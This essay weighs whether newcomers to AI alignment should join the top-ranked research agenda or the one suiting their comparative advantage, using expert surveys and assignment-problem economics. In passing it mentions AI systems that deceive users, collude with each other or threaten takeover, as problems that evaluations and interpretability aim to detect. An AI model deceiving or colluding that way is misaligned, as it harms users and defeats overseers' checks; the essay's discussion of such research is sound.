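# Choosing an alignment research agenda: comparative advantage or the top-ranked agenda

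## Alignment agendas and two rules for choosing among them

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, and to find out when they do not. They divide the work into agendas, or lines of research, each with its own problem, methods and argument for why success would make AI safer. Someone entering the field has to choose one, usually with little experience, and researchers do not agree on which agendas will succeed.

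Suppose a graduate with a master's degree in machine learning has two job offers. One is from a large team in interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. The other is from the few people behind the learning-theoretic agenda, who want a mathematical theory of intelligent agents precise enough to define what it means for an AI and a human to be aligned. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual map of the field, estimates that the learning-theoretic agenda has the equivalent of three full-time researchers, while the branch of interpretability that reverse-engineers models has 100 to 200. The graduate could do either job and wants the one that does more to make AI safe.

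### The main agendas

The number of agendas depends on how finely one cuts. Arb Research's map has about 70. Its companion *Methodology* admits that the unit is loose: similar methods may hold an agenda together, or similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Some agendas have a clear leadership and a shared plan, while others are little more than a label for what many people happen to be doing. Most of what a newcomer will hear about falls into six broad groups:

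- Interpretability researchers look inside a trained model for an explanation of what it does, and those in the mechanistic branch try to recover the actual algorithms it has learned.
- Alignment training changes the model itself, by rewarding or demonstrating the behaviour people want. (Arb Research files most of this under "iterative alignment"; *technical ai safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) has it as "value learning".)
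- Scalable oversight is the search for ways of supervising AI systems that still work when the systems know more than their supervisors, for instance by having two of them argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- Evaluations measure what a model can do and how it tends to behave, including whether it could help someone build a weapon or would deceive its users.
- Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on what agency, optimisation and concepts are, in the hope that the results will hold for systems far more powerful than today's.
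- Multi-agent safety deals with what happens when many AI systems interact, since systems that are safe one at a time may still collude or compete destructively.

The groups overlap. For example, a detector that checks a model's internal states for signs of lying uses interpretability methods and may serve as an evaluation.

### Who tells newcomers what matters

Few newcomers work out for themselves which agendas matter most. They pick this up from career advisers, AI companies, mentors, funders and expert surveys, and normally only the surveys include an actual ranking.

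The best-known source from career advisers is probably *AI safety technical research*, a guide by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good with their careers. Parts of it date from 2022 and 2023. It ranks technical safety research among the most valuable career paths that 80,000 Hours has identified, but it does not rank agendas. It lists several "exciting approaches" in no stated order, including interpretability, learning from human feedback, control of untrusted systems and robustness. It warns that people in the field strongly disagree about what will work. The graduate would learn from it that theoretical jobs are scarcer than empirical ones, and that some people will probably think their work useless whichever agenda they join.

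AI companies publish lists of open problems. For Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, from January 2025, the company's alignment scientists each described problems they thought important, then sorted the results into categories. They call the outcome a "tasting menu". They wanted research that AI developers would find useful for making their future systems safe, which is a narrower aim than identifying the work that matters most for the field. The list also reflects more than importance. Anthropic's scientists say they lack the capacity to pursue many of the directions themselves. On mechanistic interpretability, they refer the reader to another team's blog but add that there is "ample space for other approaches" to understanding what a model is thinking. They describe one such approach, checking whether a model's written reasoning reflects its real reasoning,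 as important but underexplored, which is already a judgement about where more help is needed.

Mentors have a more direct influence because they propose specific projects. Many people now enter the field through a fellowship programme, a funded training period in which newcomers do research under supervision. In Anthropic's programme, mentors pitch ideas to fellows, who choose one and spend four months on it. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 35% of past fellows went on to work full-time at the company. Fellows can choose from the projects the available mentors want done without ranking agendas, and for many of them the choice may set the direction of the next few years.

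Funders show their priorities through their budgets. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* in 2025 set aside roughly $40 million, to be spent over five months, for research areas that the foundation and its advisers thought offered "high leverage". Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* offered grants of up to $1 million, and others of $1 million to $5 million or more, for work on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of the most advanced systems. Grantmakers also look for gaps. MATS's *Coefficient Giving* describes a fellowship stream in which newcomers learn grantmaking from the staff of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The fellows assess possible grants by importance, neglectedness (how little effort an area receives relative to what it could use) and tractability, and they pitch neglected work to potential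 grantees.

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a ranking of alignment agendas, though it covers AI reliability and security, a wider field. From a list of 105 research areas, 53 specialists rated the ones they knew from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. Importance measured agreement that solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Tractability measured agreement that an additional $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Each area's "promise" score was the product of its two averages, with a maximum of 25. Research on how abilities emerge as models grow came first with 21.25 (5.00 × 4.25), though only three or four people had rated it. Six of the top ten areas concerned better tests for dangerous capabilities.

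The choice of scale matters a good deal for the graduate. Eight areas in the survey scored high on importance but low on tractability, including attempts to understand models in depth, which is close to what the interpretability team does. Such work ranks near the top on importance alone, but lower when the two scores are multiplied.

### The two rules

There are two ways to act on all this advice.

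Rule one: join the agenda ranked highest for the field.

Rule two: join the agenda where you add most, given your skills and what others will do.

Choosing the top-ranked agenda requires only a ranking, so everyone who trusts the same ranking will choose the same agenda. If people choose by comparative advantage, two people with the same beliefs about AI can choose different agendas, and one person's choice can change from year to year.

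Hardly anyone defends rule one without qualification, but *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* (tlevin, 2022) comes close. It advises effective altruists, people who try to find the ways of doing the most good, to "pick the most important thing" and to choose something else only if they have good reason to think that differences in personal fit outweigh the large differences in importance. The advice is about whole career paths, but the reasoning also applies to agendas. A year later, tlevin kept the reasoning but changed the recommendation for most people to governance work, which had come to look more tractable than before, while alignment research had come to look less so. A ranking can be revised faster than a researcher who follows it can change direction.

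The recruiting plan of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, illustrates rule two. Its alignment agenda was initially built around scalable oversight and honesty. The team plans to break the open questions into well-defined problems within existing disciplines such as theoretical computer science, then find and fund people with the right expertise who do not yet work on alignment. A complexity theorist can justify taking up one of those problems if few others could solve it and the theorist would add less elsewhere, even without believing that it belongs to the most important agenda in the field.

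### Why a ranking of agendas does not rank them for one more person

The two rules can recommend different agendas because the usual ranking compares whole agendas, while the graduate is deciding where to put one person. That decision depends on marginal value, the good that one more researcher does on an agenda. Marginal value can differ a lot from the average good done by the people already there because of diminishing returns, meaning that each additional researcher adds less than the one before. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* gives the usual reason, that people generally take the most valuable options first. For example, a research group with money for three people hires one from each discipline it needs, so a fourth would duplicate one of them.

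The field's portfolio is how its researchers are divided among agendas at a given time. In an invented example, the field has five people, four in interpretability and one in theory. The first interpretability researcher contributes 10 units of good, the second 8, and each later one 2 fewer, so a sixth would add nothing. The first theory researcher contributes 6 units, and each later one 1 fewer.

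| | Interpretability | Theory |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers now | 4 | 1 |
| Total good done now | 28 | 6 |
| Average per researcher | 7 | 6 |
| Total with every useful place filled | 30 | 21 |
| Good added by the next researcher | 2 | 5 |

Interpretability has the higher total output, the higher average output and the higher potential output with every useful place filled. An expert could correctly rank it first on any of these grounds. The sixth person should still join theory, because that raises the field's output from 34 units to 39, while joining interpretability would raise it only to 36. If V(n) is the good an agenda does with n researchers, ranking agendas by total importance means comparing V(n), but a newcomer should compare V(n+1) − V(n), which can be small even when V(n) is large.

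Rule two does not always favour the smaller agenda. Suppose the graduate is so well suited to interpretability that they would do three times as much good there as a typical recruit, but is only typical in theory. They would add 6 units in interpretability and 5 in theory, so under rule two they would join the bigger interpretability team. The choice also depends on who else is moving. If three other newcomers are about to join theory, a typical graduate joining after them would add only 2 units there, the same as in interpretability.

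Real agendas are more complicated than this in at least two ways. First, 80,000 Hours points out that returns diminish little at the margin in a large group, so the 151st interpretability researcher probably adds about as much as the 150th. That does not restore rule one, because what matters is how much the 151st adds compared with the fourth theorist, and the 150th and 151st could both add a lot or both add little. Second, returns in a small group may rise before they fall. In a group working on difficult mathematics, a fourth person who can check proofs might add more than the third did.

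The survey by O'Brien and colleagues goes part of the way towards a marginal ranking. Its tractability question is marginal, since it is about an additional $10 million, but its importance question is about solving an area's problems outright. Respondents did not separately score how much effort each area already receives. A foundation placing a $10 million grant could use the scores more or less as they stand. The graduate is deciding how to use a career, which differs from the small research programme that $10 million pays for, and would have to add estimates of how crowded each agenda is and how good they would be at it.

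### Most advisers mix the two

In practice, the advice newcomers receive mixes the two rules. The clearest formula is in 80,000 Hours' article on comparative advantage, where a person's impact in a role, leaving coordination aside, is roughly the role's marginal impact multiplied by personal fit. Personal fit here means how productive the person would be relative to others likely to take the job. The article recommends starting from that product and adjusting for what other people could do instead, as far as there is evidence about it. Even the starting point is not quite rule one, because it uses the role's marginal impact.

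Because importance and fit are multiplied, people who weight them differently are disagreeing about how much each varies between agendas. If one agenda is worth ten times another at the margin, and most people's productivity varies by a factor of two or three between them, importance decides nearly every case. Fit does so when the agendas are within a factor of two of each other and productivity varies tenfold. tlevin's reasoning assumes something like the first situation. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* argues that people should instead put personal fit first, even when it takes them outside the area they consider most important.

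Another argument for choosing by fit does not depend on how much the agendas differ in value. In *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022), a widely cited guide for newcomers, Charlie Rogers-Smith starts by admitting to having no strong view on which alignment work is most valuable and notes that the community disagrees widely. If nobody can confidently say which agenda is worth more, newcomers may as well use what they know about themselves. Rogers-Smith therefore advises them to choose between empirical and theoretical work by fit and form views on specific agendas later. The one exception concerns roles, since most people agree, according to the guide, that anyone able to set good new research agendas should do so.

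The part of rule two that concerns other people is the hardest to apply. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* argues that knowing what one can supply is useless without knowing the demand for it. The simple case, in which two friends are the only candidates for the same two jobs, is rare, and the author has found that the theory misleads people more often than it helps them. The graduate with two offers can learn a fair amount about their own abilities and can ask each team whom it would otherwise hire, but will find it much harder to learn what several hundred other newcomers are about to choose.

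## Personal fit and comparative advantage: how they differ and when each should decide

The graduate can judge personal fit one job at a time, by comparing themselves with the other people likely to take that job. Judging comparative advantage takes more information, because it depends on how the whole group would best fill all of its jobs. The two criteria often lead to the same choice of job, but they can lead to different choices even in a group of two people. 80,000 Hours shows how in its 2018 article on comparative advantage, which it published as research notes, warning that it was uncertain about many of the findings.

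### Carlie and Dave

Carlie and Dave are choosing between research and outreach. The table gives the units of good that each would do in each role.

| | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If both roles have room for everyone, Carlie and Dave should both do outreach, for a total of 7 + 4 = 11, and neither needs to consider the other. Now suppose a second person in either role adds nothing. If Carlie does outreach and Dave does research, the total is 7 + 1 = 8. If they swap, it is 2 + 4 = 6. Dave should therefore do research, even though he is worse at it than Carlie and much worse at it than he is at outreach.

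80,000 Hours calls outreach Dave's "single-player advantage", the job in which he would do most good if he ignored the possibility of coordinating with others. Research is his comparative advantage, the job in which he does most good once he takes coordination into account. Personal fit is a third measure, a person's productivity relative to the other likely candidates. (80,000 Hours' topic page *Personal fit* defines it more loosely, as the chance of excelling in a job.) If Carlie is the only other candidate, Dave is 50% as productive as she is in research and 57% in outreach, so he fits outreach better. Carlie is 200% as productive as Dave in research and 175% in outreach, so she fits research better. But the best allocation puts Dave in research and Carlie in outreach, the job each fits less well.

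The same arithmetic applies to agendas if theory replaces research and interpretability replaces outreach, with one open position in each. Carlie would do 2 units of good in theory and 7 in interpretability, while Dave would do 1 and 4. Carlie should take the interpretability position and Dave the theory one, even though an adviser who knew only Dave's numbers would send him to interpretability.

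### Ricardo's test gives the opposite answer

The textbook definition of comparative advantage differs from the one in the 2018 article. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' glossary entry *Comparative advantage*, one person has a comparative advantage over another in producing something if they can produce it at a lower opportunity cost, meaning they give up less of something else.

The standard example comes from foreign trade. In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), Ricardo supposed that a quantity of cloth takes a year's labour from 100 men in England and 90 in Portugal, while a quantity of wine takes 120 men in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal makes both goods with less labour. But wine takes 1.2 times as much labour as cloth in England and only 0.89 times as much in Portugal, so England should make cloth and Portugal wine. The two countries need 390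 men in total if each makes both goods for itself, but only 360 to get the same goods if they specialise and trade. In a footnote to the chapter on foreign trade, Ricardo applies the reasoning to two workers. One is 20% better than the other at making hats and 33% better at making shoes, so the better worker should make only shoes and the other only hats.

Costinot and Vogel (2014), in *Beyond Ricardo*, a guide to later models of this kind, write the test as a comparison of ratios. For Carlie and Dave, it compares what each would produce in theory with what the same person would produce in interpretability:

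Carlie: 2/7 ≈ 0.29

Dave: 1/4 = 0.25

By Ricardo's test, Carlie has the comparative advantage in theory and Dave has it in interpretability, because Carlie gives up 3.5 units of interpretability for each unit of theory and Dave gives up 4. This is the reverse of the allocation that 80,000 Hours correctly found to be best. The article explains its result by saying that Dave is "relatively less bad" at research, which is false if "relatively" refers to ratios. It then gives the correct explanation, that Carlie would give up 5 units by doing research and Dave only 3.

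### Why single places call for differences

Heckman (2023), in *Notes on "Assignment Problems and the Location of Economic Activities"*, lectures on a 1957 paper by Koopmans and Beckmann, treats the problem of filling each place with one person so that total output is as high as possible. Write a₁₁ for what person 1 produces in place 1, a₁₂ for what person 1 produces in place 2, and so on. Putting person 1 in place 1 and person 2 in place 2 is best if

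a₁₁ + a₂₂ > a₁₂ + a₂₁,

which is the same as

a₁₁ − a₁₂ > a₂₁ − a₂₂.

With Carlie as person 1 and interpretability as place 1, the second line reads 7 − 2 > 4 − 1, or 5 > 3. Heckman gives an example with the same structure, where one worker would produce 1 at the first firm and 9 at the second, and another would produce 2 and 11. By ratios the first worker belongs at the second firm, but total output is higher with that worker at the first firm (12 rather than 11). Heckman concludes that neither absolute advantage nor comparative advantage (in the ratio sense) settles such cases. The best assignment depends on opportunity cost in a broader sense. When Dave takes the only interpretability place, that cost includes everything Carlie could have done there.

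Ricardo's test is correct for a different situation, where output rises in proportion to effort and any number of people can move between jobs. Suppose a field has many Carlies in interpretability and many Daves in theory, and the goal is to produce as much theory as possible while keeping interpretability output constant. Four Carlies move to theory, which adds 8 units of theory and removes 28 of interpretability. Seven Daves move the other way, which restores the 28 units and removes 7 of theory. The field gains a unit of theory and loses no interpretability, so comparing ratios identified the right people to move. With one place on each agenda, only a one-for-one swap is possible, and the field loses 3 units of interpretability and gains only 1 of theory.

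MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.581 International Trade* (2013) distinguishes matching, where people and positions are both in limited supply, from sorting, where one side is unlimited. Alignment involves both. A newcomer with two job offers, or a mentor with one free slot, faces a matching problem. Over ten years, an agenda may create positions for whoever is good enough to fill them, which is closer to sorting.

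Ricardo's test gives the same answer however much a unit of theory is worth, because multiplying both people's theory output by the same number leaves the order of the ratios unchanged. With single places, the answer can change. If each unit of theory turned out to be worth four times as much, Carlie would do 8 units of good there and Dave 4. Carlie should then take the theory job, because the total would be 8 + 4 = 12, compared with 7 + 4 = 11 if Dave took it. The answer changes once theory is worth more than three times its original value. So people choosing between single places need to know their skills and also have some estimate of what the agendas are worth to work out their comparative advantage. People who follow rule one take that estimate from a ranking.

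In some cases the two rules nearly coincide. Carlie is roughly twice as productive as Dave in both jobs, so the example mostly shows what happens when one candidate is stronger all round. Heckman considers the pure version, in which output is a person's ability multiplied by the quality of the place. Suppose Dave would do 6 units of good on one agenda and 3 on another, and Carlie exactly twice as much on each. Carlie should take the place on the more valuable agenda, because the total is then 12 + 3 = 15, compared with 6 + 6 = 12 if they swap. Ricardo's test doesn't favour either assignment, because the ratios are equal. If alignment researchers differ mainly in general ability, the strongest should fill the most valuable places and the rest should look elsewhere. Specialised skills count for more if researchers differ mainly in the kind of work they are good at. But when a strong person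 makes the biggest difference in a weak team, for instance because nobody else there would notice a mistake, total output is highest with the best person in the weakest place.

### When one agenda's value depends on another

So far the total has been a sum, but 80,000 Hours points out that many roles are complementary, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. For example, an event needs marketing to get an audience, and the marketing is useless without the event. Two agendas could be complementary if one developed detectors for deception and the other built tests of whether they work.

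Ricardo's allocation is best again when the two outputs are complements. If the total is their product, Carlie in theory and Dave in interpretability give 2 × 4 = 8, while the other allocation gives 7 × 1 = 7. MIT OpenCourseWare cites a 1961 result by the economist Jones that explains why. In Ricardo's model, the efficient assignment of countries to goods maximises the sum of the logarithms of their productivities, which is the same as maximising the product. Dividing both sides of 2 × 4 > 7 × 1 by 7 × 4 gives Ricardo's test, 2/7 > 1/4.

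This reversal does not appear in the 80,000 Hours article, because its appendix lowers Dave's outreach from 4 to 3 without comment. With 3, Dave has both the higher ratio in research (1/3 against 2/7) and the smaller difference (2 against 5), so he should do research according to both tests. The appendix then uses several production functions, formulas for how talent on each side combines into total value. In the table, T is the total talent in theory and I is the total in interpretability.

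| Total value | Carlie in interpretability, Dave in theory | Swapped, if Dave's interpretability is 4 | Swapped, if it is 3 | Both in interpretability, if Dave's is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T + I, one useful place each | 8 | 6 | 5 | 7 at most |
| √T + √I | 3.65 | 3.41 | 3.15 | 3.32 |
| T × I | 7 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| √T × √I | 2.65 | 2.83 | 2.45 | 0 |
| T² + I² | 50 | 20 | 13 | 121 |

The sum of square roots has smoother diminishing returns, so doubling the talent on both agendas multiplies the total by only 1.4. Dave belongs in theory whether his interpretability output is 3 or 4. The simple product has complementarity without diminishing returns. Raising both inputs by 50% multiplies the total by 2.25, while doubling one of them only doubles it. The product of square roots has both complementarity and diminishing returns, and it ranks the allocations in the same order as the simple product.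 In both product rows, Dave's place depends on whether his interpretability output is 3 or 4, a difference nobody could measure in a real researcher.

The sum of squares has increasing returns, so talent is worth more where there is already a lot of it. Both people should then do interpretability, which is what each would have chosen alone. But 80,000 Hours notes that increasing returns can also lead someone to leave the work they do best and join a person who is very good at something else. Suppose Dave would produce 5 in theory and 3 in interpretability. If he did theory while Carlie did interpretability, their total would be 5² + 7² = 74. If he joined Carlie, it would be (3 + 7)² = 100. An agenda that needs several people to make progress might give a newcomer a similar reason to join, even if they are better at something else.

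Complementarity also matters in large groups, where comparing ratios works well. 80,000 Hours imagines 30 Carlies and 30 Daves who can either do direct work or take a well-paid job and donate the money. A Carlie would produce 3 units in direct work or donate $4, a Dave would produce 1 unit or donate $2, and each direct worker costs $2. If all the Daves donate, their $60 pays for all the Carlies to do direct work, which produces 90 units. If instead 20 Carlies donate, their $80 pays for the other 10 Carlies and all the Daves, who together produce 60 units. The Daves should therefore be the donors, even though each can give only half as much as a Carlie.

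### When comparative advantage should decide

80,000 Hours gives three conditions under which comparative advantage becomes important. The first is diminishing returns or complementarity. Without either, people can take the job where they would do the most good, as when Carlie and Dave both went into outreach for a total of 11. Alignment probably meets this condition, since teams have a limited number of positions and need several kinds of skill.

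The second condition is that other people respond to what you do. Suppose Dave will take the interpretability job whatever Carlie does. Carlie would then add nothing there and 2 units in theory, so Carlie should do theory, the reverse of the ideal allocation. But if the interpretability team would hire Carlie instead of Dave, its output would rise from 4 to 7, a gain of 3, and Carlie should apply there even if Dave then did nothing useful.

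According to 80,000 Hours, how far a community responds depends on whether people hear what it needs, act on it, and agree about what is best. In alignment, disagreement is the obvious obstacle. Someone who thinks theory is worthless will not switch to it just because Carlie has filled the interpretability post.

In an ordinary market, prices can coordinate people's choices. Heckman shows that some set of prices will always lead people who consider only their own returns to the best assignment. In the example, if whoever took the interpretability place had to pay 4 units, Carlie would be left with 3 there, which is better than the 2 from theory work. Dave would be left with nothing and would choose theory for 1. Any charge between 3 and 5 would have the same result, and neither would need to know the other's numbers. 80,000 Hours observes that no market pays people in line with the good they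 do on any significant scale, so newcomers cannot infer their comparative advantage from salaries.

The third condition is a mismatch between the skills people have and the skills the group needs. If half the jobs are in research and half in operations, and half the people are best at each, everyone can do what they fit best. If 70% of the people are best at research, some of the extra 20% may do more good in operations. A mismatch makes it more common for someone to do more good outside their best fit, but this can happen even when people have the same abilities. In a footnote, 80,000 Hours gives the example of Carlie and Dave, who both have an ability of 2 in research and 7 in outreach. If there is one place in each, one of them should do research, for a total of 9 instead of 7. Neither has a comparative advantage over the other in the textbook sense. They only need to take different jobs,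 and either could do the research.

80,000 Hours judged in 2018 that the effective altruism community met all three conditions to some degree. In alignment, the second condition looks weakest for a person choosing alone. The graduate would do better to treat most other people's choices as fixed and go where their marginal contribution is largest, which makes personal fit a main consideration again.

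The case for comparative advantage is stronger when one person can see all the candidates and all the places, or when the candidates can talk to each other. In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd and a colleague named Matt were considering whether to run the organisation or to earn money and fund it. They compared the two arrangements and concluded that Todd would be better at running it and Matt could earn more. Todd became chief executive, even though he might have done more good by earning if each had decided alone. A fellowship programme that assigns newcomers to mentors could make the same comparison on a larger scale.

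### The formula with relative fit

80,000 Hours tried to put these considerations into one expression, which it called very rough:

Impact = (C + R) × (P + F)

C is the career capital the job offers (skills, connections and reputation that someone can use later), R is how much good the role itself could do, and P is personal fit. F is "relative fit", or how good the person would be at the job compared with other members of the community.

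The formula fails on the article's own example. If we leave out career capital and measure each role's potential by Carlie's output, the potential is 2 in research and 7 in outreach. Carlie is the only other candidate and the only other member of the community, so Dave's personal fit and relative fit are both 1/2 in research and both 4/7 in outreach. His score is 2 × (1/2 + 1/2) = 2 for research and 7 × (4/7 + 4/7) = 8 for outreach. These scores are double his original numbers, so he would choose outreach, which is the wrong job when Carlie would respond. Relative fit compares people within a single role, so adding it cannot account for what Carlie would give up in the other role.

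It works better to subtract the group's total without Dave from its total with him. Without Dave, Carlie would do outreach and the total would be 7. If Dave does research, the total is 8, so he adds 1. If he takes the only outreach place, the total is 6, so he takes away 1. For a real job, this means estimating what the newcomer would contribute and subtracting what the group loses because someone else can't have the place. 80,000 Hours lists a similar question beside its formula: how promising are your other options compared with what the other potential hires might do?

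The article's reasons for considering personal fit are stronger than its reasons for also considering relative fit. People who fit their jobs well achieve more, build more career capital and are more likely to stay. Other people may not respond to their choices, and they themselves may not fully share the community's aims. A newcomer could reasonably let these reasons settle a close decision, since they probably can't estimate well what dozens of strangers would do instead.

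### Compared with whom?

Estimating comparative advantage requires a comparison group, and people often pick the wrong one. The 2018 forum post *comparative advantage in the talent market* warns against using one's friends. Someone may be among the best in the community at starting projects but conclude that they should do something else because their friends are all better. The post recommends comparing oneself with the community in most cases, and with a wider group when outsiders can fill the same roles.

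Kuhn's *Some stories about comparative advantage* describes people comparing themselves with imagined colleagues. Effective altruists agreed that their movement should reach a wider range of people, but each assumed that a more outgoing member would do it. They were picturing their most sociable friends, but the movement was largely made up of studious mathematicians and philosophers. Kuhn suspected a similar error when the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit, struggled to fill its vacancies. If a job stays empty because people keep leaving it to someone better suited, some of them must be wrong. Kuhn was guessing at people's reasons, and one reader suggested that low pay could also explain the vacancies. The philosopher Will MacAskill commented that thinking about comparative advantage can encourage a fixed view of one's abilities. Starting nonprofits was not the comparative advantage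 of MacAskill or co-founder Toby Ord in 2009, but MacAskill was glad they had started Giving What We Can.

For people who belong to several communities, 80,000 Hours suggests weighting each one by how much they share its aims and how much it responds to them. The assignment problem implies a more concrete comparison group, made up of the people who might actually take one of the places. For the graduate's theory job, that could include mathematicians who have never worked on alignment. If UK AISI succeeds in recruiting complexity theorists from outside the field, a graduate whose mathematics is unusual among alignment newcomers may be an ordinary candidate. For a post that requires several years of alignment experience, the group is much smaller, so comparing oneself with all mathematicians would be misleading.

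### When newcomers change the comparison

The comparison group also changes over time. A reader of *comparative advantage in the talent market* gave the example of C, who is 50% better than D at operations and 75% better at research. Operations has the higher priority, so C goes into operations and D into research. Later, someone better than C at operations joins. C would now be more useful in research but finds it hard to switch. The reader concluded that people should consider their comparative advantage over a whole career, and that C should have gone into research from the start.

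As another reader pointed out, that conclusion ignores the good C does before E arrives. How much this matters depends on the numbers, and we can use some from Carlie and Dave's case. Suppose a newcomer, Erin, will arrive after some years and would produce 8 in interpretability and nothing in theory. Each agenda has one useful position, which goes to the better candidate, and nobody can switch agendas.

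| | Total per year before Erin arrives | Total per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie chose interpretability, Dave theory | 8 | 9 |
| Carlie chose theory, Dave interpretability | 6 | 10 |

If Carlie chooses interpretability over theory, the field gains 2 units in each year before Erin arrives and loses 1 in each year afterwards. Over 30 years, Carlie should choose interpretability if Erin will take more than 10 years to arrive, and theory if Erin will arrive sooner. If Carlie could retrain easily, the present gap would be worth filling regardless of when Erin arrives.

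Nobody knows who will join the community, so people comparing themselves with its future members have to guess which skills newcomers will bring. 80,000 Hours expects a growing community to come to resemble the general population, which favours skills that are rare in that population. One reply under the forum post similarly proposed comparing oneself with the whole world, as a stand-in for the community's future members. Another reader pointed out that growth also changes what a community needs. If it grew tenfold, it might need ten times as many operations staff but only two to five times as many people working on strategy. The same reader saw this as a weak reason not to specialise in a subject that needs only two or three experts, because a growing community may find them anyway. The learning-theoretic agenda might be such a subject, or it might be able to use thirty people. The graduate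 should ask its researchers which they expect before spending years on the mathematics.

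## How far rankings and judgements of fit can be trusted

The graduate's choice depends on how much more valuable one agenda is than the other and how much better they would be at one than at the other. Expert surveys offer some evidence about agendas, and studies of research output and the experience of fellowship programmes offer some about people, but neither estimate is reliable enough to take at face value.

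### What the expert surveys agree on

The most detailed recent survey is by O'Brien and colleagues. They invited 515 researchers, starting with the first author on each paper they had chosen as an example of an area, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. The participants, about half of them academics, made 546 assessments, about five per area, and 29 areas went unranked because too few people had rated them.

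Respondents agreed closely about some areas and hardly at all about others, even within interpretability. Validating and applying interpretability methods came 13th of the 76 ranked areas, with some of the strongest agreement in the survey. Feature and circuit analysis, which tries to identify the internal components that produce a model's behaviour, came 60th, with the second-strongest disagreement. Individual ratings of it typically lay about 1.6 points from the average on a 1-to-5 scale. For a graduate considering an interpretability team, the relevant ranking therefore depends on which kind of interpretability work the team does.

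With so few raters, chance alone could move an area many places in the ranking. The published variances imply a standard error of about 2.9 on the score of 10.86 for feature and circuit analysis, if the errors in importance and tractability are independent. Moving the score by one standard error either way would put the area anywhere from 40th to 73rd. The same calculation puts validating interpretability methods between 6th and 18th. The scores are fair evidence that specialists rate validating interpretability methods above feature and circuit analysis, but they give no grounds for preferring the 8th area to the 16th.

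Respondents may also have favoured their own work. O'Brien and colleagues could not check for this bias because the answers were anonymous. All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both importance and tractability.

Earlier surveys gave a broadly similar picture. An interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research nonprofit FAR AI, asked 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 which research direction would reduce existential risk most. Mechanistic interpretability got the most votes, six, but two people were against it. Governance research and black-box evaluations, which test a model's outward behaviour, got four votes each. Evan Hubinger thought interpretability was the only robust way to rule out deception by a model. Ajeya Cotra thought black-box evaluations could provide up to 85% of what was needed. She thought interpretability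 might provide all of it, but only after breakthroughs that there was probably no time for. They disagreed about how much certainty safety requires and how long the field has, and more data on interpretability would not resolve that disagreement.

The company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in 2024. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop report that respondents were most excited about evaluations and interpretability and least excited about theoretical work. O'Brien's respondents also favoured evaluations and ranked theory low, with decision theory 53rd and embedded agency (the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about) 59th.

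Evaluations do well in all three surveys, which is some evidence in their favour, but weaker evidence than three independent verdicts would be. AE Studio's respondents were good at predicting how their peers would rank the agendas, which could mean that they had weighed the same evidence or that they had picked up the same conventional wisdom. They also thought that the field was not on track to solve alignment and that its agendas did not cover the plausible approaches well. The samples also had gaps, as AE Studio recruited almost entirely through a post on the forum LessWrong, and FAR AI's interviewer could not get an interview with anyone from MIRI, an institute long associated with theoretical work.

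Rankings also go out of date. Hubinger told FAR AI's interviewer that the best work was now all empirical, but that empirical work had looked much less promising three or four years earlier, when there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. Someone who had followed the earlier ranking would have trained for theoretical work.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) does not score research priorities. Its organisers drew proposals from the International AI Safety Report and other recent frameworks, then revised them over several rounds of comments from conference participants to bring out points of broad agreement. This process identifies problems that hardly anyone dismisses, but it does not measure how much people disagree about everything else. O'Brien and colleagues note that the 2025 edition did not rank research directions.

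### Disagreements that more respondents would not settle

A larger survey would reduce sampling error, but some experts disagree because they want different things. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that the term covers several ideals and that these lead to competing priorities. Two experts could agree on every fact about an agenda and still rank it differently if one mainly wants to prevent an AI takeover and the other mainly wants AI systems to show good judgement in society.

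Rankings also depend on the criterion used. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares safety techniques by the number of ways each could fail. The two that come out best are Scientist AI, a proposal for systems that explain the world without acting in it, and iterated distillation and amplification, in which a model repeatedly learns to imitate a person working with copies of the model. O'Brien's respondents ranked the second technique only 47th. The two results are compatible because the technique may have few ways to fail once built, but it carries a high "safety tax", the extra cost of the safer approach, which companies in a race are unlikely to pay. O'Brien's respondents gave it 4.00 for importance but only 3.22 for what $10 million could achieve.

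Even the wording of a question can change the answers. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) asked forum readers and a panel of 14 researchers whether they agreed with short statements, including one that understanding how language models learn is underrated compared with instilling specific behaviours. One reader, Vasco Grilo, objected that his answers to many of the statements could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on definitions. Another had to change an answer after learning what a question meant. Some surveys with large samples cover related questions instead. For example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to prioritise risks, not research.

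None of these surveys measured how many times more valuable one agenda is than another, which is their most serious gap for the graduate. O'Brien's top area has over four times the score of the bottom one, but the scores come from levels of agreement, and an average of 5 instead of 4 does not make an area 25% more valuable. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed in an interview with FAR AI that most of what people in the field do is about three times worse than what they would do if they understood the situation better. That is one person's impression, and it concerns everything people do, not just their choice of agenda.

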